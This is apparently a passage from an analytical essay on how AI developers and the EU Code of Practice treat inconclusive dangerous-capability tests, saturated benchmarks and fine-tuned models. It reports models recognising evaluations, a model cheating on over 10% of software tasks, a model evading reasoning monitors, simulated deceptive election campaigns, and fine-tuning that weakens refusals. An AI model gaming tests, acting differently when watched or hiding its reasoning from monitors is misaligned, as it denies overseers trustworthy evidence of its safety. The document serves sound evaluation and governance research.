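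An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's 2023 policy was outdated, and that since a revision in October 2024 its safety levels had referred to sets of safety measures. The company later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy did not include them. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but its main list of revisions did not mention it explicitly. The spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at will, saying that the board of directors must approve any change.

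Anthropic's reasons for the precaution are convincing, since it had no grounds for a pass and the safeguards were ready, but they do not answer the criticism about the earlier promise. A developer that treats an inconclusive result as a fail should specify whether it takes on all the duties that follow a fail or only the safeguards. The developer can also change those duties while the result is still unresolved. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin, but the definition of Critical it applied to Astra in September was unchanged from the 2025 version.

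The distinction also matters to a company that builds an agent from these models. A better test could still clear a model that is labelled High only as a precaution, but a recorded fail is harder to overturn. A company that sees only the label can't tell whether the model failed a test or was labelled as a precaution.

### Was Opus 4's status ever resolved?

Anthropic's launch documents leave open whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and the company's corrections to the system card in July and September 2025 did not change that. The biology tests that Anthropic listed for Opus 4.1, an updated model released in August 2025, were mainly meant to rule out ASL-4, with some automated tests for ASL-3. This suggests that the company's attention had moved to the next threshold, but it is weak evidence about whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

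A developer has little reason to resolve an unclear result once the safeguards are working and a newer model needs testing. But if developers follow up only on the models that look most dangerous, the known outcomes will mostly be fails like Astra's, and treating unclear results as failures will seem to cause fewer false alarms than it does. To measure the true rate of false alarms, developers would also need to finish testing some models they expect to pass.

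## Claude Opus 4.6: tests that stopped telling safe from unsafe

Anthropic's tests could separate stronger models from weaker ones when it launched Claude Opus 4, but nine months later most of its automated tests of autonomous research no longer could. Anthropic called these tests saturated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, and said it would probably stop using them. It still had to decide whether the model was over the danger threshold, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

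### Scores above the cut-off

The hazard was automated AI research, which could speed up AI progress so much that Anthropic's ways of assessing risk no longer work. The threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model at this level needs ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. For such a model, Anthropic must also explain in writing the main risks of it pursuing harmful goals and how Anthropic has reduced them.

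These were rule-out tests. A model that can't do the tasks can't do the job, so a low score counts as a safety pass. A high score is inconclusive because the job also involves long projects and teamwork, which the tasks leave out.

| Task | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
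| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 on two versions |
| Helping a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |

The last two scores were below the cut-off, so they could have counted as passes, but Anthropic did not rely on them. In the first row, an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) more than doubled the model's best result. This suggests a good reason not to rely on the low scores, which may reflect the scaffold rather than the model.

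The cut-offs were also hard to reconcile with one another. Anthropic tracks a lower level of autonomy, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On the test for that level, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems, just short of the 22.5 required, even though it exceeded most of the cut-offs for the higher level.

The problem extended beyond autonomy. Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's hacking tests and was the company's first model to exceed the lower cut-offs on all six of its short computational biology tasks.

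### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the last five because some of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view. Each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

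In March 2026, the independent evaluator METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the figure of 0 out of 16 somewhat overstates the original result, and that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers. METR rated this a minor issue, meaning that it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. Without a fuller description of the follow-up, METR could not tell how much any pressure had mattered.

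The follow-up would have favored no even without any pressure, because Anthropic went back only to the people who said yes. A yes therefore counted only if the person gave it twice. This is the all-fail rule, which removes false alarms but can't correct a mistaken no. Some of the 11 people who said no may have been thinking of a harder threshold.

The question also asked only whether the probability was above 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. That would be a weak pass for a developer that has to show a model is below a threshold.

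Anthropic changed the sample too. Earlier surveys focused on heavy users of its models, while this one included people in infrastructure and general research. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who seldom use a model know less about it. The new group's median estimate of their productivity gain from Opus 4.6 was 100%, and individual estimates ranged from 30% to 700%.

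Daily use of the model may be better evidence than the vote. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans and to keep track of large codebases. When Anthropic examined how its developers used Claude Code, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job should seldom fail such tasks. But Anthropic did not publish the number, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence is.

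Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called its position a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". The company still met the requirements for a model that had crossed that threshold, by publishing the written case as the *Sabotage Risk Report* on 10 February. It had taken precautions with Opus 4 because it could not give that model a pass, but it took them with Opus 4.6 despite giving a pass.

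### What Apollo's withdrawal amounts to

The autonomy tests measured what Opus 4.6 could do, while Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for signs of misalignment, was looking at how the model would behave. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January.

Anthropic's system card includes a statement that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no instances of "egregious misalignment" but "observed high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo believed that learning much about the model's alignment would require substantial further experiments and a significant amount of time. It therefore "decided to not provide any formal assessment". According to the statement, Apollo's testing should not be treated as evidence either way about the model's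 alignment.

The verdict is inconclusive because Apollo's preliminary tests were uninterpretable and its formal assessment is missing. Apollo explicitly ruled out treating "no egregious misalignment found" as a pass. Leaving Apollo out of the summary would also mislead readers by showing them only the evaluators who had reached a conclusion.

The cause of the withdrawal also matters. Apollo needed more time because the model recognised the tests, whereas running out of time for unrelated reasons would not be evidence about the model. It is unclear whether recognising the tests makes misalignment more or less likely, because a misaligned model would have a reason to look out for tests but also a reason not to mention them.

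The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.6, over three working days, and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. That looks like the opposite of Apollo's finding, although the two groups used different tests. The institute then asked the models directly:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
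|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests and less likely to say so. An evaluator who only counted how often the model mentioned being tested would have concluded that its evaluation awareness had fallen. The institute warned that this awareness complicated its results, because the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage.

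### METR doubts that the tests would have caught a problem

In its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with that conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Three of Anthropic's claims concern the model's goals:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Agree |
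| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |

The second claim is that the assessment found no problem, and the third is that it would have found one if it existed. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over the third claim, which concerns the assessment's sensitivity. METR expected models to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial. It said the results were not very informative unless Anthropic investigated how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour.

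METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably at least twice as often as Opus 4.5, although METR had not compared the two rigorously. None of the known cases was severe, but METR thought there might be others that nobody had found.

If the assessment could easily have missed a problem, the argument depends more on the first claim, which Anthropic listed under "prior expectations". That claim is based partly on Opus 4.5, a similar model that people had used widely without signs of dangerous goals. METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the older model's behaviour to be strongly reassuring.

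By March, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less sure of its conclusion without this evidence. Real use is good evidence because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. But this evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it would not reveal a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle go unnoticed for months after release, though it considered this very unlikely.

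METR was also dissatisfied with the evidence on capabilities. It did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. It recommended more rigorous tests, which it believed were still feasible.

METR's review has two versions because Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first comments. The second version drops two significant objections and six minor ones, but its overall conclusion is the same. METR recommends the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version. METR reported that the only change it made at Anthropic's request was to reword one minor point about the model's training.

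### A score in the dangerous range

Anthropic had the reverse problem in September 2026, when a model's score suggested that the hazard was present. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of whether the model could run a deceptive political campaign on social media. Anthropic classes a model as Tier 2 if it can run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can also build relationships with its targets, exploit their trust and change their long-term beliefs without their noticing.

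Testers put a version with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms, where it could create accounts, publish posts and track the response over several weeks. The simulation sometimes banned its accounts or limited its posting. In one scenario the aim was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other to inflame divisions between demographic groups. These are the median scores from eight attempts at the hardest level, out of a maximum of 32:

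| Model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model was at or near the highest score the simulation could measure, so the test could no longer distinguish models just below the threshold from those just above it. Claude also simulated the targets, and what persuades Claude may not persuade people.

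Both points are reasonable, but the second applied equally to earlier models. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic had concluded from this kind of test that the model was "well below" the ability to run an autonomous operation. In the polarisation scenario, Opus 5 scored only 2.5 points less than Mythos 5.1.

One could defend treating high and low scores differently. Tier 2 requires a model both to run the campaign and to manipulate real people. A model that can't run the campaign in a simulation lacks the first ability, so a low score can rule Tier 2 out. A high score demonstrates only the first ability. If that was Anthropic's reasoning, the test could produce a pass or an inconclusive result but never a fail, and the company should have said so before running it. Because it gave its reasons alongside a high score, readers can't tell whether any score would have counted as a fail.

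Anthropic did not clear the model either. It said that it was strengthening its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test, and that the fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario. But it did not say it would apply the Tier 2 safeguards in the meantime, which its approach to Opus 4 would require.

### Likelihood ratios close to 1

As a test saturates, the likelihood ratio of a high score moves towards 1. Suppose that before saturation, 98% of models that can replace a researcher score above a cut-off, as do 10% of models that can't. If the probability that a model can replace a researcher was 20% before the test, a high score raises it to 71% and a low score lowers it to 0.6%.

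Now suppose that models improve until 95% of the safe ones also score above the cut-off. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 98/95, or 1.03, and raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 20.5%. A low score would still lower it to 9%, but few models get one. The test still flags the same share of dangerous models, but its specificity has fallen from 90% to 5%. High scores can't be counted as fails without blocking nearly every safe model, or as passes without clearing nearly every dangerous one.

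Evaluation awareness makes clean results less informative. Suppose an alignment test catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If the probability of misalignment again starts at 20%, a clean result lowers it to about 10%. If misaligned models recognise the test three times out of four, and behave like aligned models when they do, the test catches only 19% of them. A clean result then lowers the probability only to 18%, while a fail still raises it to 48%. These rates are invented, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, so METR wanted Anthropic to measure the effect of evaluation awareness.

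Repeating a faulty test adds little evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic ran each of its autonomy tests 30 times on Opus 4.6, which gives a good idea of the scores the model can reach but not of whether those scores indicate danger. Even if repeats of the saturated test were independent, ten high scores in a row would raise the probability of danger only from 20% to 25%. In practice, a safe model that scores above the cut-off once will usually do so again, so the probability would stay close to 20.5%.

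An uninformative result doesn't change the prior probability that a model has a dangerous capability, so it is reassuring only if that probability was already low. A new model is usually more capable than the last one, which means its prior should be higher, and a saturated test can't lower it.

The same problem affects an agent that runs on several versions of one model. If the example agent's fine-tune had an inconclusive result because the test was saturated, running that test on the fine-tune with the adapter would probably give another high score. The developer would fill in the missing result without learning much about the hazard.

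### Finding evidence of another kind

Some of the tests on Opus 4.6 could still distinguish between models. In one, PhD-level experts used it to help write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. They made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been unable to rule out the hazard if the average had been below 1.8, a cut-off it had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts. The result passes under either cut-off, so loosening it did not change the outcome.

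Even this test was better for checking a model against a distant cut-off than for comparing two models. People using Opus 4.5 made only 5.6 critical errors, but they had four days to work, while the Opus 4.6 group had three.

The obvious next step for the influence test is to use human participants, since Tier 2 depends on how people respond. Researchers would have to do this without deceiving participants about real candidates or elections, which may limit how realistic the test can be.

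Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a more difficult test may be just as recognisable. Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic or monitor real use. They can also try to interfere with the model's awareness directly. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to being in a test and repeated some of its behavioural audits. A month later, METR still recommended investigating how often the model recognised the tests and what difference it made.

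OpenAI has had to qualify its results for similar reasons. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

By November 2026 the problem had grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a new model gets the same clean results as its predecessor but recognises more of the tests, its results are weaker evidence of safety. If it can also hide its reasoning from a monitor, evaluators will find it harder to tell how many tests it recognised.

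## The EU Code of Practice: passing by comparison with a model already assessed

When tests can't show whether a model is above a danger threshold, a developer can ask the narrower question of whether it is any more dangerous than a model that has already been assessed. The European Union has a formal rule for answering this in its Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

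As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code. The comparison rule is in the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models.

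In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four risks that every signatory with such a model has to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Independent evaluators normally test the model too, and the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

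### What can serve as a reference

A developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can pass on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk. The "safe reference model" must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. Second, the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about another company's model if it has the weights and everything else a full assessment would need. A company that only rents a model over the internet would usually know too little. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

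A reference model doesn't have to be free of the hazard, because safeguards can make the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025, so it could be a reference model for biological weapons risk even though Anthropic never established whether it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. A new model compared with it would need safeguards that work as well as Opus 4's.

### The three conditions for the new model

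The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability that does not materially raise the risk.
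3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when judging the second and third conditions and how well it knows the reference model. The Code does not give a number for either margin.

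A model that qualifies is exempt from some duties:

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent evaluators as part of the full assessment | The comparison holds for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | The comparison holds for that risk |
| An updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a developer's most capable models | The comparison holds for every risk the developer has identified |
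| A public summary of the report | The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer |
| A public summary of the developer's safety framework | All of the developer's models qualify |

The developer still has to run its own tests, maintain safeguards, monitor the model and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions.

### One model, many versions

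Under the Code, versions of a model include fine-tunes and variants with different tools or safeguards. In a comparison, "model" means a single version, but in a risk assessment it covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same ones with few or no safeguards, and any widely used ones.

In the example agent, the base model could be the reference. A successful comparison for the fine-tune would cover only the fine-tune, so the developer would need two more comparisons, one for the base model with the adapter and one for the fine-tune with the adapter. A risk assessment is broader than a comparison and should include the fine-tune with the adapter if that combination adds to the risk.

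Developers can also treat a new fine-tune as a change to a model they have already assessed. If the extra training materially alters what the model can do or tends to do, they must complete a full assessment before releasing the change, though they can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. Both routes therefore depend on whether the fine-tune differs materially from the assessed model.

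Because a comparison uses one version of each model, the choice of version can affect the result. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will usually score lower on dangerous tasks than one without that training. Comparing a new model that refuses with a reference version that doesn't would make the new one look safer than it is.

The chapter covers models, not the products built from them, so it can't provide a verdict on a whole agent. But it tells developers to consider the software around a model, and it lists access to other AI models as a possible source of risk.

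### A fine-tune that scores slightly higher

Suppose the base model answers 240 of 400 virology questions correctly (60%) and the fine-tune answers 246 (61.5%). If each model had answered a separate set of questions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from −4.2 to +7.2 percentage points.

If a developer could treat the gap as within the margin of error because the interval includes zero, many fine-tunes that really are more capable would also pass. One that was truly 7 points better would pass about 35% of the time with 400 questions and about 74% of the time with 100, so the developer could get more passes by running a smaller test.

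The safety margin can prevent this if the developer decides in advance how large a gain would matter. If the limit is 3 points and the whole interval has to be below it, the fine-tune's result is inconclusive, because its true gain could be as high as 7.2 points.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose only the fine-tune is right on 18 of the 400 questions, only the base model is right on 12, and they agree on the rest. The interval shrinks to −0.7 to +3.7 points, which is still narrowly inconclusive. If these proportions held, about 900 shared questions would be enough for a pass, compared with about 5,700 per model if each answered a separate set.

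The comparison needs some tolerance because the condition applies to every relevant benchmark. On ten independent benchmarks where ties are rare, a fine-tune exactly as capable as its base model would score at or below the base model on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the developer allowed a margin on each benchmark that chance gains exceeded only 5% of the time, the fine-tune would exceed at least one margin 40% of the time.

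A sensible limit also depends on how dangerous the reference model is. If the danger threshold is a score of 80%, a gain of 3 points matters little when the reference model scores 60%, but would exceed the threshold when it scores 78%. The conditions compare the two models only with each other, so a developer has to consider separately how close the reference model is to the threshold.

Small gains can also accumulate. If each new fine-tune scores 1.5 points higher than the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the fifth will score 7.5 points higher than the original. It is unclear whether the Code allows this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that qualified by comparison may have skipped parts of it. Comparing every fine-tune with the original model would avoid the problem.

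### When the reference model loses its status

If researchers later find that a reference model is more dangerous than its developer thought, every model that relied on it loses the basis for its exemptions. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The six-month deadline applies to the duties the developer skipped, and other duties may require faster action. If a reference model is involved in a serious incident, the developer may have to update its reports on the models that relied on it "within a reasonable amount of time". The developer must also judge a model's risks acceptable to keep it on the market. But if the problem is a faulty test and not an incident, the developer may be under less pressure to act before the six months are up.

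A model whose inherited pass has become inconclusive can keep its exemptions for six months, which is a long time in this industry. Anthropic, for example, published its system card for Opus 5 in July 2026 and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic and OpenAI were stricter with Opus 4 and Astra, respectively, adding safeguards while the results were still unclear.

If the example agent's three other configurations all rely on the base model, they will lose their passes together. The developer needs a record of which verdicts depend on which reference, or it may overlook some of those verdicts.

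### How Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic used similar reasoning in its system card for Claude Opus 5, but under its own safety policy. The company explains how it complies with the Code in a separate document.

Anthropic assessed the risk that Opus 5 would take harmful actions of its own accord mainly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, for which it had rated that risk very low. It gave Opus 5 the same rating because Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. The Fable 5 rating was an update of an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so a mistake in that assessment could affect the ratings of all three models.

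The overall capability scores resemble the virology example. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic called the two scores statistically indistinguishable. If the errors were independent, Opus 5 could be from about 5 points below Mythos 5 to 7 points above it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 130 in June 2024, so 7 points is more than five months of progress at the average rate since then. The true range is probably narrower, because the two estimates are likely to share many benchmarks and therefore some errors.

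Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 of helping to develop new kinds of biological weapon, but the automated tests did not clearly support this. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5. It also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to argue that such gains were negligible or did not materially raise the risk.

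Anthropic relied instead on a small trial in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. The proteins had to attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it gave up on making the proteins distinguish between the targets and produced 17 unranked designs. It produced nothing in the other.

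This is weak evidence. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the chance that it was the Mythos 5 run would be one in three. Opus 5 also spent much of its time checking its own work, which better instructions might have prevented. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale.

Because Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, it ran only automated biology tests and skipped trials with human participants and sessions in which experts probe the model. Skipping these was reasonable if the judgement was right, but they were the tests best able to show that it was wrong. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 5, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

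Hacking shows why the third condition is needed. Opus 5 was weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, producing 99 complete attacks on a browser component compared with Mythos 5's 132. Its safeguards matched those of Fable 5, except that Anthropic allowed all users to search source code for security flaws. Because this is a known difference in safeguards, Anthropic would have to explain why it did not materially raise the risk in order to claim the Code's exemptions, however low the benchmark scores were. Anthropic's stated reason was that the change helps people secure their own code, while attackers more often search finished programs, which is still blocked.

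### The case for skipping full reassessments

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose of the rule with the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, those two need little extra work. The listed exemptions are narrower than this suggests, because they do not include the developer's own tests. But under the Code, developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, which could reduce the work further.

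Passing by comparison could greatly reduce outside testing. The Code suggests that an evaluation team needs at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. At that minimum, testing four risks with one method each would take 80 team-days for a single configuration and 640 for an agent with eight. If seven of the eight qualified by comparison, outside evaluators would need only the 80 team-days for the reference model.

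Much of the extra testing would probably find nothing new, especially for a fine-tune trained on customer-service replies. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code has an exception for developers who look for one and can't find one. Having evaluators focus on the most capable version makes sense if the others really are similar. Requiring a full assessment of every variant could also delay fine-tunes that make a model safer.

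### Old blind spots and new hazards

A comparison repeats any mistake in the original assessment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a base model has a hazard, and the full assessment detects 80% of hazards and never raises a false alarm. If the base model passes, the chance that it has the hazard falls to 2.2%. A fine-tune that is identical in every relevant way has the same 2.2% chance, however many benchmarks confirm the similarity.

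Now suppose that fine-tuning creates a new hazard 5% of the time and that light benchmarks detect 30% of these. After a clean comparison, the chance that the fine-tune has either hazard is 5.6%. Repeating the full assessment on the fine-tune would lower this to 3.2%. If a fixed blind spot made the assessment miss the original hazard, a repeat would miss it too, so the whole improvement comes from catching new hazards. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why repeating the same tests may do little about hazards missed in the original model. Evaluators with different methods could catch both kinds of hazard, but the comparison makes their testing optional.

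Many light benchmarks measure what a model knows, so they are likely to miss changes in behaviour. For example, two models can know the same virology but differ in how readily they share it. The third condition covers differences in tendencies as well as abilities, but only those the developer knows about. The Code lists fine-tuning among the attacks that safeguards should withstand, but experiments are needed to show how often ordinary fine-tuning weakens them.

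Saturated tests are especially misleading in a comparison, because both models score close to the maximum and the tie looks like a pass. A high score against a fixed cut-off at least leaves the developer with an unclear result to explain. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude such tests, but only if developers recognise the saturation and replace them.

### Who checks the comparison

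Most of the exemptions remove a chance for outsiders to find a mistake, while the developer chooses the reference model, the benchmarks and the margins. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, that developers still partly define compliance by their own criteria, and that nothing compels them to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions they made. The comparison rule is better in one respect, because the developer has to justify its use to the AI Office.

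The AI Office may find those justifications hard to judge. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. These differences make a comparison with another company's model particularly hard to check.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations, so it could repeat a doubtful comparison itself. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

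The comparison rule appears not to have changed since 2025. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office. Work on the Code in 2026 has focused on other parts. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the safety discussion at a July meeting of signatories covered monitoring after release and what developers may do when competitors release unsafe systems. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covered who within a company should be responsible for managing risk. Neither the meeting nor the Commission's document defined a negligible margin of error, so one developer could pass the fine-tune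 that scored 61.5% while another called the same result inconclusive.

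## Fine-tunes and adapters of models that had passed

Under the EU Code, developers can rely on the base model's assessment for a fine-tune if they know of no difference between the two models that is likely to raise the risk materially. Several teams have trained hundreds of fine-tunes on harmless data to find out how often ordinary training creates such a difference.

### Harmless data, more harmful answers

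The finding comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two models that normally refuse harmful requests and trained them on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful requests answered harmfully rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a Llama 2 model. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%.

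In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how repeatable such measurements are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of the Dolly and Alpaca datasets that each had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Including a side experiment, this produced 150 fine-tuned models. Each received 440 unsafe requests, and a separate model judged whether each request had been fulfilled.

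Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests for both models on both datasets, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. The Llama fine-tunes also scored worse on average at a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, while the Mistral fine-tunes did not. Repeated tests of one fine-tuned model also gave different scores. The same model answered a request to insult Asian students with a rebuke on one attempt and xenophobic abuse on another.

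A developer with a limit of 80% would therefore pass one of those Llama fine-tunes and fail another made from the same data with the same settings. A pass applies only to the weights that were tested, so a developer who retrains the fine-tune has a new model to test.

In the side experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, which suggests that the new content of the answers matters more than the training process.

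There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to versions without "Instruct" in their names. If those versions had little training in following instructions, the harmless data may have made them better at following all requests, including harmful ones. Second, GPT-4o-mini became safer on average when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. That service checks each new fine-tune against OpenAI's usage policies before the customer can use it, and it may add other protections that outsiders can't see.

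### How far below the limit was the base model?

Much of the same Canadian team went on to test larger models and training tasks with checkable answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, put 1,840 unsafe requests to each fine-tune and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies. These are the percentages it judged harmful, for the version of each fine-tune that did best at its task:

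| Base model | Before training | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

If the limit were 10%, three of the four base models would pass, but five of their 12 fine-tunes would fail. Four of those five come from Llama 1B, which would pass only narrowly. Three of its fine-tunes exceed the limit by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

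The fifth failure is probably spurious. Models trained on multiple-choice questions learned to reply with a single letter, and some did so even when asked for something harmful. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The result is uninterpretable, but an automated test would record it as a fail. Without this failure, every fine-tune of the two base models that were well below the limit would also pass.

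A base model's fail doesn't carry over reliably either. Qwen 4B would clearly fail at 27%, yet two of its fine-tunes would pass.

The choice of test requests can also change the conclusion. After training on school maths, Llama 8B looked safer than its base model on one of the four sets of requests and less safe on another, so a developer who reran only one set could get either result.

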